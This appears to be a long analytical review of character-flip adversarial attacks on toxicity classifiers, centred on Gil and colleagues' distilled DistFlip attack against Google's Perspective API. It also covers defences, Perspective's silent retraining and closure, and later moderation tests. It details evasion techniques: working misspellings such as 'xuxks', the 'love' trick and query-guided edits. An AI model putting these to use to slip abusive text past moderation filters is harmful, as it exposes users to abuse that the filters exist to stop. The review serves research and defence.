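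The quality of the flips probably mattered more. HotFlip+ checks its top candidates on the source model, so its student had fewer poor flips to copy. Poor flips may also be harder to copy, because the gradient errors behind them depend on fine details of the source model and may have no visible connection to the text.

Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023), in *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, treat both length and consistency as part of what makes demonstrations good. They derive a bound on how far a student's situations drift from its teacher's. The bound gives a disagreement at step t of an H-step task a weight of H − t, so early disagreements count most. Shorter demonstrations leave fewer steps for drift, provided that each step is no harder to imitate. In several datasets of human demonstrations, they found that less consistent actions were often associated with worse students, and that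 covering a wider range of situations did not always help. HotFlip+ has shorter runs and, very likely, more consistent flips.

A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student, though. In Song and colleagues' experiments, copying a teacher trained with extra motor noise sometimes gave a better student than copying one trained for the exact test conditions, apparently because the noise made the teacher's behaviour smoother and easier to predict. Similarly, the most effective flip in a comment could be too obscure for any student to predict.

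The gap between DistFlip-5 and DistFlip-10 is a reason not to read too much into the ranking. Their teachers needed almost the same number of flips, 4.6 and 4.5, but the students needed 8.6 and 7.5. Beam search with K = 10 may supply slightly cleaner examples, but the difference could also come from chance in training, and Gil and colleagues give no range of results from repeated runs. Training the students on equal numbers of pairs would show how much flip quality matters by itself.

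### The speed-up and what it leaves out

DistFlip takes 12 milliseconds per flip on an Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. It needs one forward pass, while HotFlip-5 needs ten passes (five forward and five backward) and HotFlip-10 needs twenty. In measured time per flip, HotFlip-5 takes 21.3 times as long as DistFlip and HotFlip-10 takes 43.3 times as long. These ratios are higher than the pass counts, no doubt partly because the source model and DistFlip are different networks and a backward pass usually takes longer than a forward pass.

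DistFlip+ needs slightly more flips than these searches, which takes back some of the advantage. Gil and colleagues allow for this by multiplying the slow-down per flip by the ratio of flips:

HotFlip-5: 21.3 × 4.6 / 5.05 = 19.4

HotFlip-10: 43.3 × 4.5 / 5.05 = 38.6

These are the 19x and 39x speed-ups in the paper's headline claim. Both are over searches that need about as many flips as DistFlip+, and neither search is its teacher. DistFlip+ is 108x faster than HotFlip+, but HotFlip+ finds attacks with fewer flips.

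Greedy search is 16.7 times slower than DistFlip+ over the whole test set, but only about 7 times slower on the easier 85% of comments (6.1 × 2.24 / 1.88, by the same formula). An attacker who could skip the repetitive comments would therefore gain much less from distillation, and could use greedy search with only the source model prepared.

The headline figures also leave out the cost of making the student. The following estimates use the paper's timings but are not results that Gil and colleagues report. Each HotFlip+ flip takes 168.8 times as long as a DistFlip flip, so the training pairs for DistFlip+ took about

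46,000 × 0.012 s × 168.8 ≈ 93,000 s ≈ 26 hours

Once trained, DistFlip+ takes 5.05 × 0.012, or 0.06 seconds, on an average comment, while HotFlip-10 takes about 2.34 seconds. DistFlip+ therefore saves 2.28 seconds per comment and makes up for the 26 hours after about 41,000 comments. It needs about 84,000 comments to do so against HotFlip-5 and about 98,000 against greedy search. These figures exclude the time spent training the student, which the paper doesn't report.

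The Wikipedia dataset contains only about 15,200 toxic comments. Including the 26 hours, DistFlip+ would have taken longer than HotFlip-10 to attack each of them once. DistFlip-10's training pairs took only nine hours to produce, so it would have broken even with its teacher after about 14,000 comments, but it needs 50% more flips than DistFlip+.

Distillation therefore saves computing time only for attacks on very large numbers of comments. Adversarial training is one such use, but it keeps changing the source model, so a student trained on flips against an earlier version may miss the current version's weak points. Distillation may also suit an attacker who cares more about delay than total time, since twenty-six hours of preparation can be acceptable if each later attack is almost immediate.

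A semi-amortised attack, in Amos's terms, might recover some of the lost quality. The attacker already has to run the source model after every flip to decide whether to stop, and could use the same result to reject a flip that failed to lower the toxicity score and try DistFlip's next most probable choice. Each retry would add a forward pass but no gradient. Amos also describes "warm-starting", in which a trained model supplies a first solution and an ordinary search improves it. Gil and colleagues tested neither method.

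### New comments, familiar words

DistFlip clearly did more than memorise whole comments, because the test comments were absent from its training data and DistFlip+ still fooled the source model with an average of 5.05 flips, about a tenth as many as random flipping needed. The students also seem to have kept most of their teachers' skill on the easier 85%. Gil and colleagues give no separate results for the training comments, so we can't tell how much performance dropped on unseen ones.

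Toxic comments draw on a small stock of insults, so a new comment doesn't necessarily pose a new problem. A student network trained on many examples of HotFlip disguising "sucks" can reuse the disguise in any sentence. The paper prints seven comments that DistFlip-10 attacked, with eleven flips among them. Four of the flips change i to k and three change s to x, as in "dke" for "die" and "xuxks" for "sucks". These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that a few substitutions account for many of DistFlip's flips.

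Reusing successful misspellings saves effort, but it would be a narrower skill than judging how the source model will respond to an unfamiliar word. One could test the broader skill by removing every comment containing certain insults from the training data, then checking whether DistFlip can disguise those insults. The test comments in this experiment came from the same Wikipedia collection as the training comments. Comments from another website would also be a harder test, because people there may use different slang, spelling and sentence lengths.

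The source model also stayed the same. If it had an accidental blind spot for the letter k, HotFlip would have exploited it, DistFlip would have learned to do the same, and the attack would have scored well on every test comment. A classifier trained on different data might not have that blind spot.

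## The test of DistFlip on Google's Perspective API

Gil and colleagues tested whether DistFlip could also fool Perspective, a widely used classifier whose parameters Google keeps secret.

### What Perspective's score means

Jigsaw, a unit of Google, built Perspective with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team and launched it in 2017. A website sends the service a piece of text and receives a score from 0 to 1 for each of several attributes, such as insult, threat and profanity. The main attribute is toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

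At least ten crowd workers rated each comment in Perspective's training data on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic", without seeing the conversation it came from (Rieder and Skop, 2021, *The fabrics of machine moderation*). Jigsaw merged each comment's ratings into one label and trained the model on these labels. The model's score estimates how likely a reader is to find a comment toxic, so a comment that scores 0.9 isn't necessarily a worse insult than one that scores 0.7.

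A score of 0.9 also doesn't mean that nine in ten readers would find a comment toxic. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, a review of the service ahead of its closure at the end of 2026, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half harmless, unlike any real comment section. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only half of the participants agreed with Perspective about content it had rated 90% likely to be toxic.

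By 2021 Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021). Websites decide how to use the scores. The New York Times used them to choose which comments its moderators should review first, and the gaming platform FACEIT used them to issue warnings and bans. Coral Talk, a commenting system for news sites, could reject any comment that scored above a threshold. The default threshold is 0.8, according to the Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments*. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, recommended against automated moderation because the models made too many errors.

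### Misspellings made by hand

Soon after the launch, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) showed in *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* that a few typing errors could defeat the service. They took nine toxic phrases from Perspective's demonstration page and tried changes there until the toxicity score dropped, such as putting a dot inside a word, spacing out its letters, doubling a letter or swapping two. "It's stupid and wrong" scored 0.89, but "It's stuipd and wrong" scored only 0.17. The average score across the nine phrases fell from 0.85 to 0.14.

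Hosseini and colleagues also found that a misspelling that worked in one phrase was likely to work in another, so an attacker could compile a dictionary of them. DistFlip similarly reuses a few substitutions, but it learned them from a different model. Hosseini and colleagues found Perspective "somewhat robust" to random misspellings of toxic words, so an attacker still had to find the right ones. One defence they proposed was to block users whose comments repeatedly failed the check. This would catch someone who tested misspellings on Perspective, but not someone who prepared them elsewhere.

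The early model seems to have relied heavily on particular words. It still gave "It's not stupid and wrong" a score of 0.83, although the negation removes most of the insult. If most of that score comes from "stupid", disguising that one word should remove most of it.

Jigsaw welcomed the findings, according to the BBC's *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos*, and the service improved. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl and colleagues (2018) submitted the same nine altered phrases to a later version. The altered phrases now averaged 0.72, against 0.94 for the originals, and the one with "stuipd" scored 0.82. But when they deleted the spaces between words and added the word "love", all nine phrases scored below 0.40.

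### The 2019 test

Gil and colleagues randomly selected 136 toxic comments from the validation set of their Wikipedia data. DistFlip+, the student trained on the most thorough HotFlip searches, flipped one character at a time until the source model's probability of "toxic" fell below 0.5. The researchers compared Perspective's scores for the comments before and after the attack, but did not use those scores to choose flips or decide when to stop.

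The attack made an average of 5.0 flips per comment, and the mean Perspective score fell from 0.9 to 0.67. Gil and colleagues treated a score above 0.7 as "toxic", a score below 0.3 as "non-toxic" and anything in between as "uncertain". By that rule, 42% of the comments changed from toxic to one of the other two labels.

All the altered comments should have fooled the source model, since DistFlip+ kept changing each one until it did. More than half therefore failed to transfer, even though the threshold for Perspective was easier to meet. A comment's toxicity score had to fall below 0.5 on the source model but only to 0.7 on Perspective.

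The stopping rule may have lowered the transfer rate, because a comment that only just fools the source model leaves no margin for differences between the two models. Gil and colleagues used a target of 0.15 for HotFlip when they generated the training data, and DistFlip+ could have continued to the same level here. That would have taken more flips and made the comments harder to read, but more of them might have transferred. The researchers report no results for other stopping points.

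### How to read the 42%

Of the 136 comments, 57 (42%) changed label, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 34% to 50%. That interval accounts only for chance in the sampling of comments. Training DistFlip+ again, using another source model, or testing another version of Perspective might also change the result. Hartmann and colleagues say Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing a log of changes.

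A comment that drops from 0.71 to 0.69 counts as a success, just like one that drops from 0.98 to 0.05. Gil and colleagues don't give the share that fell below 0.3, but their averages offer a clue. If the 79 comments that stayed "toxic" still averaged 0.9, the 57 successes must have averaged about 0.35 to bring the overall mean to 0.67:

(136 × 0.67 − 79 × 0.9) / 57 ≈ 0.35

If those 79 comments had fallen to an average of 0.8, the successes would have averaged about 0.49. Either way, a typical success probably ended up as "uncertain" rather than "non-toxic".

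The seven examples printed in the paper make the attack look more effective. Their average score falls from 0.85 to 0.26, and the comment with "xuxks" goes from 0.93 to 0.22. However, they come from DistFlip-10, not the student that attacked the 136 comments. One example started at 0.69, already "uncertain" under the stated rule, and some of the 136 comments may also have started below 0.7. If Gil and colleagues counted those as failures, the success rate among comments that Perspective first labelled toxic would be slightly above 42%.

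The practical effect depends on how a website uses the score. A site that rejected comments above 0.8, Coral Talk's default, would have accepted all 57, along with any others that ended between 0.7 and 0.8, but one that sent uncertain comments to a moderator might have published none of them. The boundaries are also a matter of choice, and Gröndahl and colleagues give 0.40, not 0.3, as Perspective's upper limit for "unlikely to be considered toxic".

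### The missing comparisons

Gil and colleagues report Perspective scores only for comments altered by DistFlip students, not for comments altered by HotFlip itself. The scores show that some of the students' flips work on another model, but not whether distillation helped or harmed transfer.

Running HotFlip+ on the same 136 comments would have shown this. If 60% had changed label, distillation would have lost nearly a third of the teacher's successes, but if only 30% had, the student would have transferred better than its teacher. The second result is plausible because a student learns most easily from patterns that recur across many comments. It may fail to copy flips that exploit a quirk of the source model, which are unlikely to work on other models anyway. A fair comparison would also need equal numbers of flips, since HotFlip+ usually stops after fewer and extra misspellings might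 lower Perspective's score even when they don't affect the source model.

The closest available evidence on undistilled attacks comes from *TextBugger* (2018), which tested an attack of the same name on the same collection of Wikipedia comments. The white-box version succeeded on 82.5% to 94.8% of comments across three source models. The success rates fell when the researchers submitted the altered comments to Perspective. Comments made on the simplest model, a logistic regression, transferred best at 38.1%, followed by 26.4% for those made on a convolutional network and 23.1% for those made on an LSTM.

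These rates look lower than DistFlip+'s 42%, but the tests differ. *TextBugger* appears to have counted a comment as non-toxic only below 0.5, a stricter threshold than 0.7. It also excluded comments with many repeated characters, and its attack could insert spaces, delete letters and replace whole words. The results suggest that a loss of this size is normal when an attack moves to Perspective, so distillation need not be the cause.

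The other missing comparison is with random misspellings. Gil and colleagues tried random flips on the source model but report no such test on Perspective. A baseline could use five flips per comment, with both the position and the new character picked at random, or with the position chosen inside an insulting word and only the character randomised.

Edits chosen entirely at random would probably achieve little. When *TextBugger* changed 10% of the words in a comment at random, it fooled its own source models only 0.5% to 1.4% of the time. Random edits inside toxic words are a much stronger baseline. In *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano (2018) took 24 comments from Perspective's website and used the service to find the words that scored above 0.5 on their own. They then made 1,000 variants of each comment by randomly swapping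 letters in those words for similar-looking symbols, inserting punctuation or repeating letters, which produced text such as "st.VPId and ignor@Nt".

In the lighter of their two settings, each letter in a toxic word had a 50% chance of being selected for an edit. The average score fell to about 0.5 or lower for 18 of the 24 comments in this setting and for 22 in the heavier one. These edits altered more letters than DistFlip+ usually does and were tested on an older version of Perspective, but they required no gradients or source model.

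*TextBugger* also offers some evidence on how much the choice of edit matters. It compared its query-based version with an earlier attack, DeepWordBug, which picks important words but chooses at random among several ways of misspelling them. DeepWordBug succeeded on 33.5% of comments on Perspective. TextBugger, which queried Perspective and kept the edit that lowered the score most, succeeded on 60.1% while changing fewer words. The two attacks differ in other ways, but a misspelling chosen using the target's own scores evidently does better than an arbitrary one. A random baseline would have tested whether gradients from a different model are a useful substitute for those scores.

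The table brings these results together. The averages for the nine phrases are calculated from the published scores.

| Attack on Perspective | How it chose the edits | Used Perspective's scores? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseini and colleagues | By hand | Yes | Mean score 0.85 → 0.14 on nine phrases |
| Gröndahl and colleagues | Reused the same misspellings on a later version | No | Mean score 0.94 → 0.72 on nine phrases |
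| Rodriguez and Rojas-Galeano | At random inside toxic words | Only to find the words | Mean of about 0.5 or lower for 18 of 24 comments (lighter setting) |
| *TextBugger*, white-box | With access to a source model | No | 23.1% to 38.1% changed label |
| DeepWordBug | At random inside important words | To find the words | 33.5% changed label |
| *TextBugger*, query-based | By the effect on the score | Yes | 60.1% changed label |
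| Gil and colleagues | With DistFlip+ | No | 42% changed label; mean score 0.9 → 0.67 |

Misspellings made by hand for the 2017 version (second row) still lowered the later version's average by 0.22, almost as much as the 0.23 for DistFlip+ (last row). Three of the nine phrases clearly fell below 0.7, and a fourth was at 0.70. Nine short phrases are far too few to establish that the methods are equally good, and the versions of Perspective may have differed. But a test with a list of insults and some ordinary typing errors would have been easy to run. If it had also changed about 42% of the labels, knowing which words to misspell, which doesn't require HotFlip, would explain the result.

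### An easy case of transfer

Attacks tend to transfer better when the source and target models learned from similar data. The source model learned from 160,000 labelled Wikipedia comments, which Jigsaw's *Research* lists among the datasets released by Perspective's makers. Rieder and Skop say that Perspective's training data also included comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and Conversation AI says its models train on more comments than its public datasets contain. The two training sets therefore probably overlap, but no public list of Perspective's training comments exists to confirm it.

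The two models also learned a similar idea of toxicity, because both used comments that Jigsaw's crowd workers found toxic as positive examples. Perspective may have trained on some of the 136 test comments, since they came from a validation set that was withheld from the source model's training but was available to Google.

Gil and colleagues planned for this similarity, since the first step of their method is to train a source model on data resembling the target's. An outsider attacking a company's private moderation system might have no such data, because the company's users may write differently and its moderators may have their own rules for removing comments. A harder test would be to train the source model on comments from another website, labelled by other people, and then attack Perspective.

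The source model processes individual characters, while Rieder and Skop describe a production version of Perspective that represents whole words by lists of learned numbers. This difference doesn't necessarily make an attack harder, because a word-level model may treat every misspelling as the same unknown word. In 2017, Hosseini and colleagues found that most misspelled and random words received the same score of 0.34, which is a possible sign of this.

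If Perspective still worked that way in 2019, almost any unfamiliar spelling would have hidden an insult from it, and HotFlip's choice of letter would have mattered little. But scores from 2018 suggest that Perspective by then recognised some misspellings better than others, perhaps because those had appeared in its training data. A phrase with "idiiot" scored 0.94, while one with "st.upid" scored 0.38.

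Long comments may have added another mismatch between the source model and Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. If the limit already applied in 2019, flips beyond it had no effect on Perspective's score, even if they changed the source model's answer.

### Did the comments remain toxic?

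A misspelled toxic comment is an adversarial example only if people still recognise it as toxic. Gil and colleagues showed five annotators a total of 150 sentences, which included toxic comments, non-toxic comments and toxic comments altered by an attack. No annotator saw both versions of the same comment, so nobody could use the original to decipher the altered one. The annotators judged 89.8% of the original toxic comments and 87.6% of the altered ones to be toxic.

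DistFlip-5 altered these comments, but the attack on Perspective used DistFlip+. This difference probably doesn't make the result look better than it is. DistFlip-5 needs more flips than DistFlip+, so the comments in the Perspective test should, if anything, have been easier to read.

The small sample is a bigger limitation. If each group contained 50 sentences and each sentence counts as a single judgement, the 95% interval around the difference of 2.2 percentage points extends about 12 points either way. Having several people judge each sentence would narrow it somewhat. The result rules out a large loss of readability but not a moderate one. Gil and colleagues also don't report how many of the non-toxic comments the annotators called toxic, which would show how readily they used the label.

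The check also did not focus on the comments that fooled Perspective. Heavily garbled comments might be more likely both to lower the score and to confuse readers. If so, the 42% would include some that no longer worked as insults. *TextBugger* avoided this problem because the only altered texts in its human study were ones that had fooled their target. Participants gave the original label to 94.9% of the altered texts and 95.5% of the unaltered ones. Showing annotators the 57 comments whose labels changed on Perspective would have provided the same check for DistFlip+.

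## Perspective and other content classifiers since the 2019 test

Jigsaw kept retraining Perspective after Gil and colleagues attacked it in 2019, and researchers developed several ways to protect classifiers from misspellings. It is still hard to tell whether an attack like DistFlip would work today, because few recent tests involve altered characters and Jigsaw is about to close Perspective.

### A model that reads bytes

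*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) described a new multilingual model for the service that takes raw bytes as input. Language models such as BERT instead split text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces. A common insult may have its own token, which the model learns from many comments to associate with toxicity. A misspelled insult is usually missing from the vocabulary, so the model splits it into shorter pieces, perhaps "stu", "ip" and "d" for "stuipd". The model learned those pieces from other words, so they may carry little information about "stupid".

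"Stupid" and "stuipd" remain similar when represented as bytes. UTF-8, the standard encoding, stores each English letter as one byte, so both spellings are six bytes long and differ in only two places.

The model still has to group bytes, because processing long sequences is slow, but it learns the grouping during training. At each position i, it considers blocks of one, two, three and four bytes. It combines the embeddings in each block into a single vector X_{b,i}, where b is the block's length, and gives the block a score. A softmax turns the four scores into weights P_{b,i} that add up to 1, and the position's new representation is the weighted average:

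X̂_i = P_{1,i} X_{1,i} + P_{2,i} X_{2,i} + P_{3,i} X_{3,i} + P_{4,i} X_{4,i}

The model then halves the sequence length by averaging neighbouring positions and passes the result to an ordinary transformer. A flip directly changes only nearby blocks, so much of the word's representation remains intact.

Reading bytes also restores the character gradients that HotFlip needs and token-based models lack. Anyone with the new model's parameters could therefore run HotFlip on it with almost no changes to the attack.

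### Jigsaw's obfuscation test

On ordinary English comments, the new model performed about as well as the older ones. Lees and colleagues report an AUC of 97.7%, compared with 97.4% for the existing Perspective service and 98.2% for a token-based model that Jigsaw had built for comments.

They then tested the models on misspelled English comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset. They listed readable substitutes for every letter, then gave each letter in the comments a fixed chance of being replaced by a randomly chosen substitute, from 0 to 50% in steps of ten points. They compared the existing Perspective, the token-based model, the new model and mT5-small, a multilingual model from Google. None received extra training for the test.

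All four performed about equally well on unaltered comments and got worse as the replacement rate rose, but the new model declined least and scored highest at every rate above zero. The token-based model had trained on the same 4.6 billion comments and messages as the new model, so exposure to real misspellings probably doesn't explain the difference. When Lees and colleagues fine-tuned the new model on comments with a 30% replacement rate, its AUC recovered fully, to 86.0%. The same fine-tuning brought mT5-small to 84.5%, 2.1 points below its score on unaltered comments.

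Lees and colleagues say the test was not meant to represent realistic attacks. Random substitution is weaker than a targeted attack because most of its changes fall on harmless words. At the 10% rate, a 200-letter comment gets about 20 scattered changes. DistFlip+ made five flips on average, all meant to lower the source model's toxicity score.

AUC can also stay the same when an attack gets toxic comments past a website's filter. It depends only on how a model ranks comments, and the test altered both toxic and harmless ones. Suppose misspellings lower a toxic comment's score from 0.9 to 0.6 and a harmless one's from 0.3 to 0.1. The toxic comment still ranks higher, so the AUC doesn't change, but a site that rejects comments scoring above 0.7 would now publish it.

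### English kept its old model

Jigsaw launched the new model on 9 December 2021 for ten languages that Perspective had not previously supported, including Arabic, Japanese and Polish. The launch did not change the existing languages, including English. To try the new model on English, developers had to request a separate "experimental" score.

Lees and colleagues planned to move the other languages over eventually, but their paper doesn't show that Jigsaw repaired the English model that DistFlip had attacked. The existing Perspective was one of the models that lost accuracy in the obfuscation test, which suggests, if anything, that the English service remained vulnerable after 2019.

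### Correcting the spelling before classification

A website can also keep its existing classifier and clean up the text first. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a second network in front of the classifier to guess the intended words. For each word, this network receives the first letter, the last letter and a count of each letter between them, so swapping two inner letters does not change its input. It also uses the surrounding words and is trained on sentences with artificial misspellings.

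Pruthi and colleagues tested several defences on a BERT model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. Their attack tried each permitted edit to the inside of a word until the classifier made a mistake. If no single edit worked, it kept the most damaging one and searched for a second. The table gives the share of reviews that the classifier still labelled correctly.

| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
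|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random misspellings | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| Ordinary spell checker | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Word recognition, unknown words left as they are | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Word recognition, unknown words sent to a second, broader network | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Word recognition, unknown words replaced by "a" | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

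After training on random misspellings, the classifier did slightly worse against misspellings chosen to fool it than it did with no defence. This is a reason for caution about Jigsaw's fine-tuning result, because Jigsaw both trained and tested on random substitutions.

Adversarial training barely helped either, although it had given a news classifier some protection against HotFlip. Pruthi and colleagues found that their adversarially trained models did not generalise to attacks on new words, and their collection of 8,544 reviews was much smaller than the news dataset. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) distinguishes adversarial training that uses a particular model's loss from training on more general adversarial samples, so results for one type may not apply to the other.

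The most accurate word recogniser did not give the best protection. Sending unknown words to a broader network produced 6.9 wrong words per hundred, compared with 10.6 when "a" replaced them. But replacing them with "a" gave the attacker fewer distinct inputs to choose from. For every hundred misspellings of a word, the classifier received about 11 distinct inputs with this replacement and about 30 when unknown words passed through unchanged.

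Replacing unknown words with "a" could backfire in a toxicity filter. The word favours neither label in a film review, but in a toxic comment the defence would delete any insult that an attacker had made unrecognisable. The recogniser would need to cover insults and their common disguises, or the site could send comments with unknown words to a moderator. Replacement also lowered accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84% in a separate task, deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning, because it altered correctly spelled names.

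### Are byte-level models easier to attack?

Pruthi and colleagues' results seem to contradict the case for bytes. Without a defence, a single chosen edit lowered a word-level model's accuracy from 79.2% to 58.6% and a character-level model's from 70.3% to 32.6%. A word-level model treats most misspellings as the same input, so an attacker gains little by trying more of them, but each misspelling is a new input to a character-level model, and one of them may be especially damaging.

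The two findings are compatible because Jigsaw's test measured performance on typical misspellings, while Pruthi and colleagues searched for the worst-case misspelling. A byte-level model can handle most misspellings of an insult well and still fail badly on a few.

An attack like DistFlip falls somewhere between these tests. It chooses its flips carefully, but to fool a different model, and it can't search for the flips that would most affect Perspective. How much a byte-level model would help against it depends on whether the misspellings that most affect the source model are also unusually damaging to the new model, which neither test measured.

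### A guarantee and its price

A spell checker may stop the attacks that researchers test but fail against a stronger attack. In *Robust Encodings*, Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020) wanted a defence that would hold against every misspelling of a specified kind. They allowed an attacker to make one edit in every word, as long as its first and last letters stayed the same. Even "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million permitted versions, too many to test one by one.

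Their method groups similar words and gives the classifier only the group's name. If every permitted misspelling of a word falls in the same group, the attacker can't affect the classifier by altering that word. Misspelling most sentences then produces only a handful of possible inputs, and the researchers can run the classifier on all of them.

Larger groups of words give more protection but discard more information. For example, changing the middle letter can turn either "die" or "due" into "dke", a misspelling from Gil and colleagues' printed examples. If the two words share a group, the classifier can't use that word alone to tell a comment wishing someone dead from one about a deadline. If they are in separate groups, the defence has to assign "dke" to one of them. Jones and colleagues assign it to the most common word it could have come from, which may not be the one the writer meant.

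Across six language tasks, their best system guaranteed an average accuracy of 71.3% against every permitted attack. Its accuracy on clean text was 76.1%, 10.1 points below an ordinary BERT model's. Under a limited search for damaging misspellings, the ordinary model fell to 6.6% and one trained on random misspellings to 12.2%. Pruthi and colleagues' word recogniser fell to 35.3%, far below its results against one or two edits.

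The guarantee covers only permitted edits, which cannot change a word's first letter or make more than one edit in a word. DistFlip's change of "sucks" to "xuxks" does both, so the guarantee does not cover it. None of the six tasks involved toxicity, and a moderation service might not accept a loss of ten points on ordinary comments to stop a minority of users who disguise their insults.

### Silent retraining

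Outsiders couldn't tell whether Jigsaw had added any such defence to Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues found that users could not request a specific model version, so the same comment could receive a different score from one month to the next. An announcement group existed, but Jigsaw said it could not report every update there.

In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how much Perspective's scores had changed. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into an opening and a continuation. Researchers have language models complete the openings to see how toxic the results are. Perspective first scored the set before September 2020, and the team resubmitted it in February 2023. The number of openings that scored above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop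 of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%). The average score fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

Part of this fall may come from how the set was built. Its creators used Perspective's old scores to pick equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the scale, so the top quarter probably included many that the old model had overrated. Even so, the scores changed a lot for identical text. DistFlip+ lowered the average score of its comments by 0.23. If a researcher scored the original comments in 2020 and the altered ones in 2023, retraining alone might account for a good part of such a drop.

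Retraining Perspective also changed comparisons between language models. HELM, a public benchmark of language models, had used Perspective to score the output of 37 models. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored texts, 13 models received a different result on the main toxicity measure and 24 changed rank, although the benchmark was about six months old.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 140 relied on its scores as a measuring tool: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter training data for language models and 61 to evaluate such models. Another 83 evaluated Perspective itself, as Gil and colleagues did, and 18 critiqued it.

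### What closure does to replication

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests after February 2026 and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone service of this kind.

The 2019 test was already impossible to repeat exactly, because nobody outside Google can query the version of Perspective that Gil and colleagues attacked. Until the end of the year, researchers with access can still compare DistFlip+ with HotFlip+ and random flips on the current version, but the results would not show how much of the original 42% was due to DistFlip's choice of flips. After December, that comparison will also be impossible unless Google releases the model.

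Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, and they ask Jigsaw to release the model versions as well. The archive will let researchers check earlier measurements of those texts. It is much less useful for studying attacks, because attacks produce new text that it has no scores for. Someone could train a copy of Perspective on the archived scores and attack the copy, but the copy's scores for unusual misspellings would be largely guesswork.

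The replacements have similar problems. OpenAI's moderation service offers a "latest" model that the company can update under the same name. Open-weight classifiers such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let researchers keep a fixed copy, although their results also depend on a written policy that users supply and may not record. A fixed copy makes an attack repeatable, but it also gives attackers the parameters, so a HotFlip-style search or a trained generator would not have to rely on transfer against a website that uses the classifier unmodified.

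### Tests of moderation classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Most recent tests of moderation systems change the wording, the surrounding argument or an image, rather than individual characters. In *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, Achara and Chhabra (2025) tested four commercial services, including Perspective and an older OpenAI model. Translating a sentence into German and back rarely changed its rating. But when a language model paraphrased Reddit comments, OpenAI, Perspective and Clarifai each rated as safe most of the comments they had previously rated unsafe. OpenAI's service kept only 35% of its unsafe ratings.

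Some of the changed verdicts were correct, because paraphrasing can remove the offence. The researchers checked 100 harmful Reddit comments by hand and judged 16 harmless after rewriting, too few to explain most of the changes. But the test measures sensitivity to wording, so a service could do badly on it and still recognise a misspelled insult.

For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial services and found that all of them missed too much hate speech that avoids slurs and other explicit terms. Such comments get through without misspellings, so a defence against misspelling would not help catch them.

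*Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content* (2026) tested whether misleading arguments about how to label a text could sway four language models acting as moderators. Most became less accurate, and the models that did best on unaltered text were not consistently the hardest to mislead. *Old Tricks, New Models* (2026) found that the robustness of OpenAI's newer omni-moderation model to altered images depended on the dataset and the type of content. The model was less robust on self-harm images than on sexual or violent ones. These studies provide little evidence about flips, but they are reasons not to infer a classifier's overall robustness from its accuracy on unaltered inputs or its robustness on one type of content.

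Only *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of Twitch's automatic chat filter, bears directly on spelling. In a side experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o alter the spelling of 50 offensive fragments while keeping their meaning. A success rate measured on 50 fragments can have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points. GPT-4o worked from general descriptions of spelling changes and did not use a classifier's gradients to find the most damaging ones, so the experiment is closer to Jigsaw's random substitutions than to an attack by HotFlip or DistFlip.

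## Generators for images and sound

Researchers built generators for images before Gil and colleagues built one for text. They trained most of them directly on the source model's loss instead of training them to imitate a teacher attack. The image attacks show how much queries to a closed model can make up for poor transfer.

### Adversarial Transformation Networks

One of the earliest generators comes from Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*. It takes an image of a handwritten digit and outputs an altered image that the source model should read as a digit of the attacker's choice. Training minimises the sum of two terms:

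β · d(x, x′) + d(f(x′), r(f(x)))

Here x is the original image, x′ is the generator's output, f gives the source model's probabilities for the ten digits, and d measures distance. The first term keeps x′ close to x, and β sets its weight. The second term moves the source model's probabilities for x′ towards r(f(x)), a rearranged version of its probabilities for x.

Suppose the source model assigns an image of a 3 probabilities of 0.80 for 3, 0.15 for 8 and 0.05 for 7, and the attacker wants it classified as a 7. Baluja and Fischer raise the value for 7 to 1.5 times the highest probability, or 1.20, and rescale the list to add up to 1. The generator's target is then 0.56 for 7, 0.37 for 3 and 0.07 for 8. Keeping 3 in second place should discourage the generator from redrawing the whole digit.

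Each of the ten digits had its own generator. With β at 0.01, one design produced the chosen label for 66.6% of images on average. Lowering β to 0.001 raised this to 91.4%, but the altered digits looked less like the originals.

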